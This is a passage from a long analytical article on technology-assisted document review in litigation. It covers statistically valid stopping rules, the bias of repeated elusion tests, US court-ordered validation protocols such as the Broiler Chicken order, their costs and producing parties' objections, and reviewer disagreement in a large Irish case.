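People would also like to use a sample to decide when to stop a TAR 2.0 review. Lawyers code a random sample at the beginning. After each batch, they check what share of the sample's responsive documents the reviewers have reached, and they stop the first time this share meets the recall target. According to Lewis and colleagues, this rule is widely used and biased. On average, reviews that follow it achieve lower recall than reported.

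The estimate fluctuates above and below the true recall as the review goes on. The lawyers stop when it first looks high enough, which is more likely to happen when it is too high. If they stopped at a time fixed in advance, overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel out.

Suppose the sample contains ten responsive documents and the target is 80% recall, so the lawyers stop the review when reviewers reach the eighth. If all the responsive documents in the collection are listed in the order reviewers would reach them, the ten sampled documents divide the list into 11 stretches of equal average length. When reviewers reach the eighth sampled document, they have covered eight of the 11 stretches, so average recall is 73%. About 68% of reviews would stop below 80%. With 100 sampled documents, average recall rises to 79%, but 56% of reviews would still fall short. Lewis and colleagues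 demonstrate the same problem with a target of 50%.

Repeating an elusion test causes a similar problem. Practitioners often continue a review until few responsive documents are turning up, then test the discard pile. If the test fails, they use the sampled documents to train the software, review some more, and test again. Suppose the elusion rate stays at 0.2%. A sample of 1,500 has a 5% chance of containing no responsive documents and so passing an accept-on-zero test. Over five attempts, the chance of at least one pass rises to 23%. In practice, the extra review would remove some of the missed documents between tests, so the risk would not grow this fast. But the producing party still cannot claim 95% confidence from the test it finally passes.

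Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari set out what a valid repeat test requires. Once lawyers have looked at a sample, they can use it to improve the search, but not to certify the improved version. Even knowing that the first test failed affects what they do next. They therefore need a fresh sample, and must allow in advance for any further tests they expect to run. For example, a party could plan for up to five tests and accept a 1% risk of error in each. Each clean sample would then need about 2,300 documents instead of 1,500 to show an elusion rate below 0.2%. The extra review is modest, but a party that announces only its final test hides the repeated testing from its opponent. A validation protocol should therefore require it to report every test.

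### A stopping point fixed in advance

Lewis, who worked for the review software company Reveal-Brainspace, and two researchers at Georgetown University looked for a rule that would give TAR 2.0 a valid guarantee. They thought the lack of such a guarantee had held the method back and pointed out that the model agreement of the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division covered only TAR 1.0.

Their solution is to decide before the review how many of the sampled responsive documents reviewers must find. They took the idea from quantiles, the points that divide an ordered list into given shares. If the responsive documents are listed in the order reviewers would reach them, the 80% quantile is the document four-fifths of the way down, and a review that reaches it has 80% recall. Nobody knows which document it is, but a random sample of responsive documents is enough to set a limit on how far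 down the list it lies, whatever the ranking software does.

Suppose the sample contains r responsive documents and the target is 80% recall with 95% confidence. Reviewers stop when they reach the jth document in the sample, where j is the smallest number for which

P(fewer than j of the r documents lie in the first 80% of the list) ≥ 0.95

The number lying in the first 80% follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in r tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time. If fewer than j lie there, the jth lies beyond the 80% mark, so reviewers who reach it have passed that mark.

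The smallest sample that can pass contains 14 responsive documents, and reviewers must reach all of them. The review would stop too early only if all 14 happened to lie in the first 80% of the list. The chance of that is 0.8^14, or 0.044, which is within the permitted 5%. With 13 documents, the chance is 0.055, which is over the limit. At 1% prevalence, lawyers have to read about 1,400 random documents to find 14 responsive ones, compared with 38,500 to estimate recall within a five-point margin.

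Lewis and colleagues also calculated the stopping point for larger samples. The table gives some of their results, with the number of documents lawyers would have to read at 1% prevalence.

| Responsive documents in the sample | Reviewers stop after finding | Random documents to read at 1% prevalence | Upper limit on recall at that point (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 1,400 | 100% |
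| 30 | 28 | 3,000 | 99% |
| 50 | 45 | 5,000 | 96% |
| 129 | 111 | 12,900 | 91% |
| 457 | 380 | 45,700 | 86% |

Every row carries the same guarantee of at least 80% recall. A larger sample makes it less likely that reviewers will go far beyond the target, but not every increase helps, because the number of responsive documents they can leave unfound must be a whole number. With 21 responsive documents in the sample, they still have to find all of them, as with 14, and will probably read more. With 22, they can leave one unfound. That allowance stays at one through 29, so the extra documents will probably mean more reading again, and it rises to two at 30.

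Lewis and colleagues examined the other rules that claimed a statistical guarantee and found only one valid, Cormack and Grossman's Target rule. Lawyers draw random documents until they have ten responsive ones, hide these from the review, and stop when reviewers have found all ten. Cormack and Grossman had claimed 70% recall with 95% confidence. The rule actually achieves about 74%, and nine documents would have been enough for 70%. But lawyers can't choose a different recall target, and reviewers must find every sampled document. If a lawyer wrongly codes one irrelevant document as responsive, reviewers may have to read most of the collection before the software shows it to them. The 14-document version has the same weakness.

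The guarantee depends on correct coding of the sample, and it counts a document as found once a reviewer has read it, even if the reviewer wrongly marks it as not responsive and the other side never receives it. Lewis, Gray and colleagues (2023) report that recall formulas for TAR 2.0 vary and that some give logically impossible results. They attribute the variety to disagreement over what counts as a prediction when people make the final decisions. The 2021 rule measures how well the software brought responsive documents to reviewers, so a producing party that reports this number as the recall of its whole review claims more than the rule supports.

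### The cost of finding too much

Lewis and colleagues regard a review that exceeds its recall target as a failure to control costs, whereas earlier research had treated such a review as lucky. Responsive documents are sparse near the end of a review, so each extra point of recall takes more reading than the one before.

They tested this on about 160,000 news stories, choosing nine categories that ranged from common to rare and from easy to hard for software to recognize. A program simulated a TAR 2.0 review of each category in batches of 200. For each sample size, they drew 100 random samples and recorded where the review would have stopped with a target of 80%. They then added up the documents people would have read in the sample and the review.

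The smallest sample usually raised the worst-case cost of review. In one category of medium difficulty, the worst result with 14 relevant documents in the sample cost 14 times as much as the worst result with 30. In a harder category, where about 3% of documents were relevant, a sample with 14 relevant documents could lead reviewers to stop only after 759 of the 805 batches. The worst-case cost there was lowest with 129 relevant documents in the sample. The smallest sample was best for stories about Algeria, a rare but easy category. A random sample contained about 410 irrelevant stories for each relevant one, and the software could find every relevant story within 32 batches.

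The experiment used news stories with stored decisions and assumed that every document cost the same to review. In a real case, each sampled document may cost more because a senior lawyer reads it, which would favor smaller samples. The general result should still hold because the position of the last few sampled documents is unpredictable and can force reviewers to read far down the ranking.

Lewis and colleagues write that a litigant who must produce 80% of the relevant documents, and would rather produce none, is not happier if its contractor delivers 90%. The requesting party would prefer the 90%. Under this rule, however, a larger sample gives it no stronger guarantee and probably fewer documents, so it would do better to negotiate over the target than over the sample size.

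### Rules that use no sample

Many reviews stop without any random sample. Yang and colleagues compared stopping rules that don't need one, which they call heuristic. Under some simple rules, reviewers stop after a fixed number of batches, or when recent batches contain few responsive documents. If only one document in 50 is responsive, reviewers will have to read about 50 more to find the next one, and a lawyer can argue that this is no longer proportionate. Another rule also uses the number 2,399, and reviewers stop when they have read that many documents plus 1.2 for every responsive one found. A review that had found 4,500 responsive documents would stop after reading 7,799, compared with about 10,000 under the rule that Grossman and Cormack recommend.

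Cormack and Grossman's knee method plots responsive documents found against documents read. The line usually climbs steeply, then bends and flattens. Once reviewers have read at least 1,000 documents and found at least 150 responsive ones, they stop when the rate of finding them before the bend is at least six times the rate after it. If they have found fewer than 150, the bend must be much sharper. Cormack and Grossman designed the method for a recall of 70% and did not explain how to adapt it to other targets.

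None of these rules estimates recall. Yang and colleagues proposed two that do, Quant and QuantCI, which use the probability of relevance that the software has already assigned to each document. Suppose these probabilities add up to 4,000 for the 10,000 documents that people have read and 1,000 for the 90,000 unread documents. Estimated recall is then 4,000 out of 5,000, or 80%. For the documents people have read, the calculation uses the summed probabilities instead of the known number of relevant documents, because errors in the probabilities may then affect both totals and partly cancel out. QuantCI adds an approximate confidence interval.

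In experiments by Yang and colleagues, these rules came close to a range of recall targets and cut review costs substantially. But the estimates are accurate only if the probabilities are, meaning that about 30% of the documents given a 30% probability of being responsive really are. The software has learned from documents it chose because they ranked highly, and these are a poor guide to low-ranked documents. Several teams in the 2010 TREC experiments badly misjudged their own recall when they relied on such probabilities. Bin-Hezam and Stevenson (2023), in *Combining counting processes and classification improves a stopping rule*, tried to improve a rule based on the rate at which relevant documents appear by adding a text classifier.

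A producing party can reasonably use a heuristic to decide when to stop reading and then test the result on a random sample. That way, it draws the sample only when it has good reason to expect a pass. If it has to repeat the test, it must still account for the earlier attempts.

### Stopping when the question has an answer

Most recent work on stopping rules has been in medicine, where researchers search the literature for every study of a treatment or test. *A Generalised and Adaptable Reinforcement Learning Stopping Method* (2025) presents one of a group of methods in which software learns from data when to stop. According to *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening* (2026), such methods still aim at a recall target, and rules with a statistical guarantee ignore the cost of reaching it. That paper instead weighs the cost of further reading against the value of a better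 decision.

Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews*, ask whether the studies already found are enough to answer the review's question. Their main rule stops screening when the confidence interval for a diagnostic test's accuracy lies entirely above or below a chosen threshold. Across 135 sets of studies, the rule reached the same conclusion about sensitivity, the share of sick patients whom a test identifies, as the full evidence in 93% of cases. It found only 42% of the relevant studies and left 74% of the documents unread.

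The new rule compared less favorably with older rules than the paper's conclusion suggests. One version of the knee method left 75% of the documents unread and agreed with the full evidence in 98% of cases. The new rule had a clearer advantage in estimating how often a test wrongly identified healthy people as sick. It left 85% unread and agreed in 97% of cases, while the knee method left 75% unread and agreed in 99%.

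Fletcher and Stevenson say that parties to a lawsuit, unlike medical reviewers, have to reach a target recall. The federal rules set no such figure, but their method still would not suit a producing party. The people who stop searching in a medical review are the ones who need the answer, whereas a producing party would be deciding that its opponent had enough evidence. A company investigating its own files could use such a rule, and so could a requesting party working through a large production it had received. Weighing costs against benefits is closer to the proportionality test in Rule 26, but the producing party pays for the reading and stands to lose if the missing documents turn up. If it also set the value of finding them, it could justify stopping at almost any point, so the parties or the judge would have to agree on that value before the review began.

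## Court-ordered validation protocols, 2015–2025

A random sample can show that a review missed too many documents, but the result depends on who judges the sample and how much of it the other side sees. From 2015, several US courts settled these matters in written orders that set validation protocols. These protocols specify which documents the producing party must sample after its review, who should code them, what the party must hand over, and who decides whether the review is finished.

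### A second protocol for Rio Tinto and Vale

In *Rio Tinto PLC v. Vale, S.A. et al*, Peck (2015) approved a TAR protocol that the two mining companies had negotiated, although he had told their lawyers it was somewhat vague and generic. He attached the protocol to his opinion in case it helped in later cases, along with the lawyers' letter explaining what their vendors would do.

Peck had been urging the companies since January of that year to accept Maura Grossman as special master. Vale eventually applied for her appointment, and Peck granted it over Rio Tinto's objection. In a separate opinion explaining his decision, he called her one of the most knowledgeable lawyers available. Tredennick, who wrote about the case for the review company Catalyst, assumed that the parties' continuing squabbles had led to the appointment.

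In September 2015, with both companies' agreement, Grossman issued an order that revised the rules for validating and auditing their reviews. According to Ahmadia and colleagues, the order was meant to determine whether each company's production was adequate. Eight years later, Grossman was still offering the order to litigants as a model.

### The Broiler Chicken order

In 2018, Grossman wrote a longer protocol for *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*, in which buyers of chicken accused US producers of conspiring to raise prices. She signed it as special master in Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Gilbert's court (Gilbert, 2018). It applied to both plaintiffs and defendants.

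The first part covered the search. A party that chose TAR had to name its software and vendor, describe in general terms how it would train the model and which documents it would leave out, and list its quality checks. The other side had seven days to raise concerns, and could also suggest training examples, which the producing party could refuse. Unlike MSL in *Da Silva Moore*, the producing party did not have to show its opponent the training documents.

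The second part covered validation, which began once a producing party reasonably believed it had found substantially all the responsive, non-privileged documents. The party divided the documents left after culling into groups and drew a random sample from each.

| Group | Sample if the party used TAR | Sample if people read everything |
|---|---|---|
| Documents the review marked responsive, including privileged ones | 500 | 500 |
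| Documents that people read and rejected | 500 | 2,500 |
| Documents that nobody read because of the software's ranking | 2,000 | No such group |
| Total | 3,000 | 3,000 |

Next, the party mixed the 3,000 documents together and gave them to a lawyer who knew the case and the requests. This lawyer coded each one as responsive or not without knowing which group it came from or how anyone had coded it before. A coder who knew that a document came from the discard pile would have a reason to code it as not responsive, because every responsive document in that pile counts against the review. The party could still choose a lawyer who had worked on the original review and might well read the requests in the same narrow way.

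The producing party then had to give the requesting party and the special master three things:

- a table of all 3,000 documents, with the group each came from and the coder's decisions on responsiveness and privilege;
- a copy of every responsive, nonprivileged document in the sample that the party had not already produced or selected for production;
- the recall estimate and the figures used to calculate it.

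The party could withhold its irrelevant documents, which removed one of the main objections to sharing training sets. But the opponent then could not check the documents the coder rejected, so it had no way to detect whether the coder had read the requests narrowly.

After studying this material, the requesting party met the producing party to discuss whether the review was substantially complete. If the people or the software had missed a substantial number of important, nonduplicative documents relative to the number found, the producing party had to continue the review and validate it again. If the parties could not agree, Grossman decided, and either could ask the judge to review her decision.

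The order does not specify how to treat the result of a second validation. As with elusion tests, repeating the validation raises the chance of passing by luck. The risk is smaller here because the requesting party sees every attempt and can take the earlier ones into account.

### Calculating recall from three samples

This is stratified sampling, which the TREC organizers had also used to score their teams. To estimate recall, the producing party multiplies the share of responsive documents in each sample by the size of the group it came from. Suppose people and software have reviewed a million documents with these results:

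| Group | Size | Responsive in the sample | Estimated responsive documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked responsive | 100,000 | 450 of 500 | 90,000 |
| Rejected by people | 50,000 | 25 of 500 | 2,500 |
| Unread | 850,000 | 40 of 2,000 | 17,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | | 109,500 |

The review found about 90,000 of an estimated 109,500 responsive documents:

recall = 90,000 ÷ (90,000 + 2,500 + 17,000) = 82%

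A plain elusion test would have given a higher recall of 85% (100,000 out of 117,000), because it would have counted all 100,000 documents marked responsive as correct and ignored the 2,500 that people wrongly rejected. The two extra samples of 500 documents corrected the estimate by about three percentage points and also help to locate the problem. In this example, the software's ranking missed seven times as many documents as the human readers did, so reading further down the ranking would help much more than retraining the readers.

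Most of the uncertainty in the recall estimate comes from the unread documents. With 40 responsive documents in a sample of 2,000, the exact 95% interval for the elusion rate is about 1.4% to 2.7%, which means between 12,200 and 23,100 missed documents. Recall could therefore be from about 78% to 86%. The sampling error in each of the other groups moves the estimate by less than one percentage point in either direction, so it makes sense to take two-thirds of the sample from the unread documents.

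### What counts as a good enough result

In an appendix to the order, Grossman wrote that a recall estimate of about 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, provided that a knowledgeable lawyer has coded the sample blind. She added that a review could be adequate with somewhat lower recall, or inadequate with recall in or above this range. The parties also had to consider how many documents the review had missed and whether these were new and important or repeated what the other side already had.

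In the worked example, the coder found 65 responsive documents that the review had missed, and the requesting party would receive all of them except any privileged ones. If they are all copies of routine price lists, further review would probably add little. If one of the 40 unread documents is instead an email in which two competitors agree to cut production, recall is still 82%, but the requesting party has a good reason to ask for more.

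The sample cannot show how many more such emails there are. One document in a sample of 2,000 represents 425 in an unread group of 850,000, but the 95% interval runs from about 11 to more than 2,300. A sample large enough to estimate recall may therefore contain only one or two of the most important documents, or none. Reading the missed documents in the sample gives the parties an additional warning, but finding no important ones there is weak evidence that the review found them all.

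### The same test for human reviewers

The protocol applied whether or not a party used software, a requirement that Bauer described as unique in a 2018 comment for the University of Richmond's law and technology journal. Courts had traditionally accepted a lawyer's professional judgment that a review was complete unless the other side could show a deficiency. When technology-assisted review (TAR) arrived, judges worried about how it worked and asked for statistics. Grossman then asked for the same statistics from people who read every document.

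Bauer expected this to push parties toward TAR. Human assessors' recall had varied so widely in Grossman and Cormack's 2011 comparison that a party relying on manual review might spend a large sum and still fail. That comparison used unusually successful TAR submissions, so her argument that a failed TAR review is easier to repair is more convincing. After a failed manual review, people may have to recheck their decisions one document at a time, while a team using TAR can correct the training decisions and have the software rerank the whole collection within hours.

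The order required validation of both TAR and manual review, so a party could no longer avoid validation by choosing manual review. This also addressed Peck's concern that stricter checks on TAR would drive parties back to older, unchecked methods. The calculation still excluded keyword searches used for culling.

### Later orders and the parts they kept

*City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), decided later that year in the same federal district, concerned a plan to search with keywords. The plaintiffs accused a drug company of breach of contract, racketeering and antitrust violations over a prescription medicine. The defendants offered to discuss extra search terms if the plaintiffs reasonably believed that certain categories of documents were missing. The plaintiffs wanted a random sample of the null set, here the documents the keywords had not matched.

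Magistrate Judge Iain Johnston adopted the plaintiffs' proposal. eDiscovery Daily Blog's *Court Sides with Plaintiff's Proposal, Orders Random Sample of the Null Set* reports that the defendants had to draw a random sample of the null set after their production and hand over any responsive documents they found. Johnston set a confidence level of 95% and a margin of two percentage points, which Innovative Driven's *Court Holds that Math Matters for eDiscovery Keyword Search* converts to about 2,400 documents. He rejected the argument that this was too costly. The law firm McGuireWoods notes that he considered the duty of reasonable inquiry under Rule 26(g) and the proportionality test in Rule 26(b)(1).

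The defendants' alternative would have left the plaintiffs to guess what was missing without seeing the excluded documents, a difficulty Pauline Hyles had faced two years earlier. Johnston's order gave the plaintiffs evidence without requiring them to prove a deficiency first. The check it required was simpler than the one in *Broiler Chicken* because it covered only the documents the keywords had left out and did not test the people who read the rest.

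In 2020, Magistrate Judge Lawrence Leonard adapted Grossman's order for an antitrust case about peanuts in Virginia. Much of the wording in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia's *In re Peanut Farmers Antitrust Litigation* (2020) is identical, including the blind coder, the table of sampled documents and the passage on 70% to 80% recall. Leonard made three changes:

- He combined the documents that people had rejected with those that nobody had read, so the producing party drew only two samples.
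- He reduced the sample of documents marked responsive to 300, and let its result determine the size of the second sample. The second sample had to be large enough to estimate recall within three percentage points at 95% confidence, up to a limit of 2,500 documents.
- He left disputes to the court instead of a special master.

Combining the groups saves some reading, but it makes it harder to tell whether people or software caused the omissions. The limit of 2,500 can also make the sample too small to meet the three-point target. If the review in the worked example followed Leonard's order, the second group would contain 900,000 documents, about 2.2% of them responsive. The producing party would need to sample roughly 4,100 to reach a three-point margin. With 2,500, the margin would be about four points, so the producing party could comply with a less precise estimate than the first half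 of the rule suggests.

### When the parties disagreed: Diisocyanates

The order in *Broiler Chicken* records many points on which the parties had agreed. In *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, a case about chemicals used to make polyurethane, the parties could not reconcile their proposals. The defendants had collected more than ten million documents and, before reviewing most of them, asked for an order approving their search terms and TAR method. The plaintiffs asked for an order imposing their own. James Francis, a retired magistrate judge serving as special master, recommended that the court refuse both requests (Francis, 2021).

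The defendants proposed to stop after finding 70% of the number of responsive documents predicted by an opening sample, and then to check the result with an elusion test. Francis found their plan unreasonable in two main respects. The recall figure would cover only the TAR stage and ignore what search terms had already removed. And although the defendants were using continuous active learning, they would not look at the contents of the last batches, which show roughly what the next ones would be like. If the last batches hold a few unimportant invoices, there is little point in reading on, but if they still contain "hot" documents, the reviewers should continue.

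Francis accepted that recall and an elusion test might be enough for a party using only keywords or TAR 1.0, but thought a party with a better tool had to use it. This makes the validation standard depend on the method, which Peck had warned against in *Rio Tinto*. The extra work is small, since reviewers have already read the last batches. Francis's rule could still discourage a party from choosing the better method if a court applied it to more expensive checks.

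Grossman was the plaintiffs' expert. The plaintiffs' plan extended the *Broiler Chicken* design to a sample of 5,000 documents from four groups, with 500 from the documents marked responsive and 1,500 from each of the others. The fourth group was documents that search terms had removed. The defendants also had to continue reviewing until two successive batches contained no more than 5% to 10% responsive documents, none of them new or more than marginally relevant.

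Francis thought this went beyond what the law required in two ways. He considered a fixed percentage for the last batches arbitrary, because a defendant might reasonably stop even if more than 10% of those documents were technically responsive but unimportant. He also objected to including reviewers' mistakes in the recall calculation. Courts generally had not required this, he wrote, and by the end of a review it was too late to correct a careless reviewer. A responsible party would monitor its reviewers as they worked. A court that left out their errors could compensate by expecting recall of, say, 72% or 75% instead of 70%.

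That adjustment would be about right for the worked example, where including reviewer error lowers recall from 85% to 82%. But the effect depends on how accurate the human reviewers are. If the coder had found 100 responsive documents in the sample of 500 that they had rejected, the review would have missed another 7,500 documents and recall would be 77%. To know how large an allowance to make, the parties would need to draw the sample that Francis thought unnecessary. His point about timing is also open to question, because a producing party can reread the rejected documents after a bad result, as expected under the *Broiler Chicken* order.

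The order in *Broiler Chicken* required sampling the documents that human reviewers had rejected. Three years later, a special master declined to impose such sampling on defendants who objected. His report shows how much the earlier protocols depended on the parties' agreement.

### Validation as a diagnosis

Courts have also used validation to investigate a production after a complaint. In *BCBSM v. Walgreen* (2023), health insurers sued Walgreens over prescription drug prices. Walgreens objected to the 28 initial plaintiffs' productions, and in May 2023 the court appointed Grossman to resolve the dispute. According to eDiscovery Today, an industry blog, she bargained over how much testing was reasonable.

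She sent both sides the *Rio Tinto* and *Broiler Chicken* protocols as possible models. The insurers preferred parts of *Broiler Chicken*, and the defendants preferred parts of *Rio Tinto*. The defendants also wanted the insurers to answer a list of preliminary questions, but she was concerned that the answers would reveal the lawyers' confidential preparation. She then let the defendants draft their own plan, which would have required the insurers to review 86,072 documents just to confirm that there was a problem and work out where it might be. She called the plan "unduly burdensome, overly complex".

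Her replacement had three parts. The insurers answered 35 requests for information about their estimates of prevalence. They drew eight random samples totaling 6,000 documents, mixed them together and had lawyers familiar with the case code them blind. Finally, someone had to declare under penalty of perjury that they had carried out the exercise blind and that the information was accurate and complete. Grossman did the calculations herself and gave the results to both sides for comment.

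The declaration matters because every protocol of this kind relies on the producing party to follow it. An opponent cannot see whether the coder worked blind or whether the party replaced an unfavorable sample. Grossman issued a further order on remediation in 2024, which suggests that the validation had found a problem.

### What the other side is told

Other courts have required validation without prescribing how to do it. In February 2024, the federal court in California handling *Social Media Adolescent Addiction*, which involved claims that social media companies had harmed young users, ordered that each party "shall take reasonable steps to validate its review process" (quoted by Ahmadia and colleagues). The parties had agreed that some validation was appropriate, but disagreed about how much information to share and what the requesting party had to show before it could ask for more.

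The following month, another order in the same federal district, in litigation over sexual assaults on Uber passengers, required Uber to disclose its recall and prevalence figures but set no minimum for either. Uber had agreed to provide the two percentages, but the parties disputed whether it also had to disclose the numbers used to calculate them.

Those numbers affect how reliable a percentage is. A party that found eight of the ten responsive documents in a sample and a party that found 800 of 1,000 can both report 80% recall, but the 95% confidence interval is about 44% to 97% for the first and about 77% to 82% for the second. The counts can also show whether the party included documents that its reviewers rejected. A requesting party that receives only the percentage cannot check any of this, which is why the table in *Broiler Chicken* listed every sampled document.

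Francis drew a similar distinction in *Diisocyanates*. He wrote that cooperation means trying in good faith to agree, which parties can do without reaching agreement. Transparency requires them to disclose enough information to make the discussion, and any court review, meaningful.

Courts still had to settle these details case by case in 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) describes a dispute over a plan by Express Scripts, a company that manages prescription benefits, to use continuous active learning in litigation over insulin prices. The two sides disagreed about training, when to stop, how to validate, which validation documents to disclose and whether to set a recall target. According to Exterro, a software vendor, the plaintiffs objected to sampling only the null set and wanted a sample from the whole collection. By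 then, nobody disputed that some validation was necessary. In a *Joint Status Report* (2026) filed in July in a case involving Pacific Inpatient Medical, the parties were still asking the court to choose between competing methods of validating TAR, and they disagreed about how to validate search terms.

### Cost, and who pays it

The advisory firm KordaMentha estimated in *Orders reveal new method of validating TAR (Technology Assisted Review) search results* (2018) that the expert coding in the *Broiler Chicken* protocol would cost $20,000 to $25,000. At 50 documents an hour, coding 3,000 documents takes 60 hours, which implies a lawyer's rate of about $330 to $420 an hour. A validation sample costing that total would have added about 3% to the cost of the whole review in *Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems*.

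The cost does not fall much in a smaller case, because the sample needed for a given precision depends mainly on prevalence and very little on the size of the collection. In a lawsuit with 20,000 documents, reading 3,000 for validation would be a substantial part of the work. The *Broiler Chicken* order let a party object that the prescribed samples were disproportionate, first to its opponent and then to the special master. The much larger plan that Grossman rejected in *BCBSM* would have taken more than 1,700 hours and, at KordaMentha's rate per document, cost about $570,000 to $720,000.

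A producing party normally pays for its own search and for testing it. In *Lawson*, the court instead made the requesting party, Spirit's former chief executive, pay for the TAR review he had pressed for. Ahmadia and colleagues report an award of hundreds of thousands of dollars for two levels of attorney review, which had taken 3,620.9 hours. The ruling concerned the cost of a whole review, but the same reasoning could apply to an excessive validation demand. The prospect of paying discourages a requesting party from asking for more checking than the case justifies. It would also deter one with little money from asking for a check it needed.

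Producing parties don't always support their claims of burden with good evidence. In *Diisocyanates*, some defendants estimated the cost of broader search terms by assuming they would have to read 75% of the documents to reach 70% recall, though they conceded that the figure varied from case to case. Grossman replied that teams using continuous active learning typically read only one or two irrelevant documents for each responsive one. Francis did not find the defendants' estimates reliable enough to justify rejecting the plaintiffs' terms outright.

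### Producing parties' objections

Lawyers for producing parties argued that protocols like Grossman's reversed the normal order of discovery. Weiner and Backhouse, of the large employment law firm Littler Mendelson, made this argument in *"Transparency," "Discovery-on-Discovery" Type Disclosures, and Party-Opponent Validation in eDiscovery* (2019). They pointed out that the word "transparency" does not appear in the federal rules and that no rule requires a party to have its opponent validate a production. In their view, an opponent who thinks a signed response is inadequate can ask a judge to intervene, but must first identify a deficiency.

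Case law supported parties that resisted scrutiny of their document review. In *Winfield v. New York City* (2017), a federal court refused to become a "super-manager" of a party's internal review without evidence of something like gross negligence or that particular documents that probably existed were missing. In *Entrata v. Yardi* (2018), a court in Utah refused to order a party to disclose its TAR methods and results because the opposing party had given no specific reason to doubt the production.

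The weakness of this position is that a requesting party may be unable to name a deficiency without seeing a sample. In *Winfield*, the plaintiffs knew little about how the software had ranked documents, and the court denied them that information. But Francis cites the same decision as a case where the requesting party got to review a sample of the documents TAR had excluded. A judge can therefore refuse to investigate the process and still let the requesting party check the results.

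Weiner and Backhouse also argued that disclosure can reveal work product, the preparatory material that lawyers may keep from their opponents under the Supreme Court's decision in *Hickman v. Taylor* (1947). A list of search terms or training examples may show which facts a lawyer considers important. This is a serious objection to the questions that the defendants asked in *BCBSM*, and Grossman refused to press them at that stage for much the same reason. It applies less well to the *Broiler Chicken* sample, which gives the opponent documents it was entitled to anyway and a list of decisions without reasons. The decisions reveal something about how a lawyer reads the requests, as any production does.

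Another complaint was that the opponent would decide when a review was finished. Under the *Broiler Chicken* order, the requesting party could object, but the special master decided, and a judge could overturn that decision. An opponent could still use objections to cause delay and expense. Weiner and Backhouse quote a 2013 article in which Francis, then a judge, warned that technical disputes over search methods could themselves take substantial resources.

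They did not oppose all such agreements. They suggested that parties negotiating a protocol should also require precise requests from the other side, and that a requesting party should give up the right to seek sanctions or further production over anything done in accordance with the protocol. Compliance would then be a defense, which producing parties would value because an order approving a method normally leaves them open to a later challenge. A requesting party should give up that right only if the protocol includes a test of the result. Otherwise, a producing party could follow every step, miss half the responsive documents and still be protected.

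Critics were right that courts had raised the standard, at least for the parties these orders covered. Before TAR, few lawyers measured how much their reviewers missed. Weiner and Backhouse thought that *Broiler Chicken*, with its enormous market and more than 1,200 docket entries, was a poor guide to an ordinary lawsuit, and they have a point about sample sizes. Francis answered the broader objection by arguing that, in a simple case, a court might assume that a properly instructed employee can search a paper file without a later check, but it can't assume the same about a software search of hundreds of thousands of documents.

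Similar arguments arose in Australia's *McConnell Dowell* litigation, where a court-appointed referee recommended that the parties skip validation, although their original protocol included it. KordaMentha reports that Justice Vickery rejected the recommendation and required validation.

### One expert's influence

Grossman did much of the research on TAR and holds patents in the field. She wrote the validation orders in *Rio Tinto*, *Broiler Chicken* and *BCBSM* as special master, and was the plaintiffs' expert in *Diisocyanates*. The Virginia order repeats long passages of her text.

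Her influence is understandable, since few lawyers had done research on measuring reviews, and Peck appointed her for that knowledge. She did not always favor the requesting party, and in *BCBSM* she rejected a plan that would have burdened the producing party far more. The arithmetic of stratified sampling is standard, and anyone can check it.

Choices that rest on judgment, such as the sample sizes and the statement that recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, deserve more caution. By 2021, the parties in *Diisocyanates* generally agreed that courts often considered that range reasonable. But courts and litigants were by then repeating a benchmark from earlier protocols, which is not independent evidence that a review at that level finds enough of the relevant documents.

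## What a high recall figure can leave out

A producing party can correctly calculate and report 80% recall and still have missed far more than a fifth of what its opponent asked for. The lawyers who coded the sample may have read the requests narrowly. Keyword filters may have removed responsive documents before the review began, so the calculation did not count them. The review may also have done well on a large request and found nothing for a smaller one, which a combined figure does not show.

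### Reviewers in a billion-dollar Irish case

The most detailed evidence on how much depends on the reader comes from a lawsuit in Ireland. The administrators of a failed insurance company sued its former auditors for negligence, claiming about $1 billion. The auditors asked for documents covering more than 15 years, so the administrators had to search over 300 million of them and recover data from more than 1,000 backup tapes.

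The administrators wanted to use a continuous active learning tool that Cormack and Grossman had built, but they needed evidence that it was as good as the leading commercial products. Between January 2021 and September 2022, a research team with a budget of about €3 million tested it against one of those products. According to ACEDS, the comparison used 169,000 of the documents. *Factors Affecting the Performance of Reviewers in a Large-Scale Technology-Assisted Review Project* (2024), by Harbison, Grossman and colleagues, describes how the reviewers behaved.

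The reviewers were barristers with experience of large reviews, paid at commercial rates. The auditors had made 74 requests, 70 of which called for a judgment of relevance. The team doubted that anyone could keep 70 requests in mind at once, so it grouped them into ten broader categories and ran a separate review for each. Reviewers worked in pairs. The partners received their briefing together, and each also coded 10% of the other's documents as a check. In five of the reviews, solicitors who knew the litigation well coded the shared documents too.

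Partners gave the same answer on 56% to 97% of the shared documents. In the category with the lowest figure, another pair agreed on 89%. These are simple percentages of agreement, so they are not comparable with the overlaps that Voorhees and others measured. The solicitors could not settle the disagreements. In two categories where partners agreed on less than three-quarters of the documents, the solicitors agreed with each partner on only 69% to 74%. Harbison and colleagues suspected that the solicitors' judgments were as subjective as those of the barristers they were checking.

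Many of the disagreements were not about borderline documents. For three categories, the researchers asked partners to choose "strongly agree", "agree", "unsure" or "not relevant". In one category, one partner chose "not relevant" and the other chose "agree" or "strongly agree" for 480 of 2,396 documents, or 20%.

Reviewers' judgments of relevance also diverged as they worked. In one four-person review, the software sent everyone similar batches, but by the 35th batch one reviewer was marking 3% of the documents relevant and the others 25%, 59% and 100%. The reviewer at 100% had gradually adopted a much broader reading of the category and kept finding "relevant" documents until the 52nd batch, long after the others had run out. People usually stop a TAR 2.0 review when few relevant documents are turning up, so the stopping point depends on how broadly they read the request.

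### Two teams, one discard pile

The manufacturer of the commercial tool recommended an elusion test. The researchers ran it twice in each category, once with the pair who had done the review and once with a different pair. In six categories they also had time for a wider check, which they called a confusion-matrix test. They sampled the documents that each of the two tools had found, those that people had wrongly rejected, and those that nobody had read. They calculated how many of the relevant documents in these samples the commercial tool had found, so a document that only the rival tool had found counted as a miss for the commercial tool.

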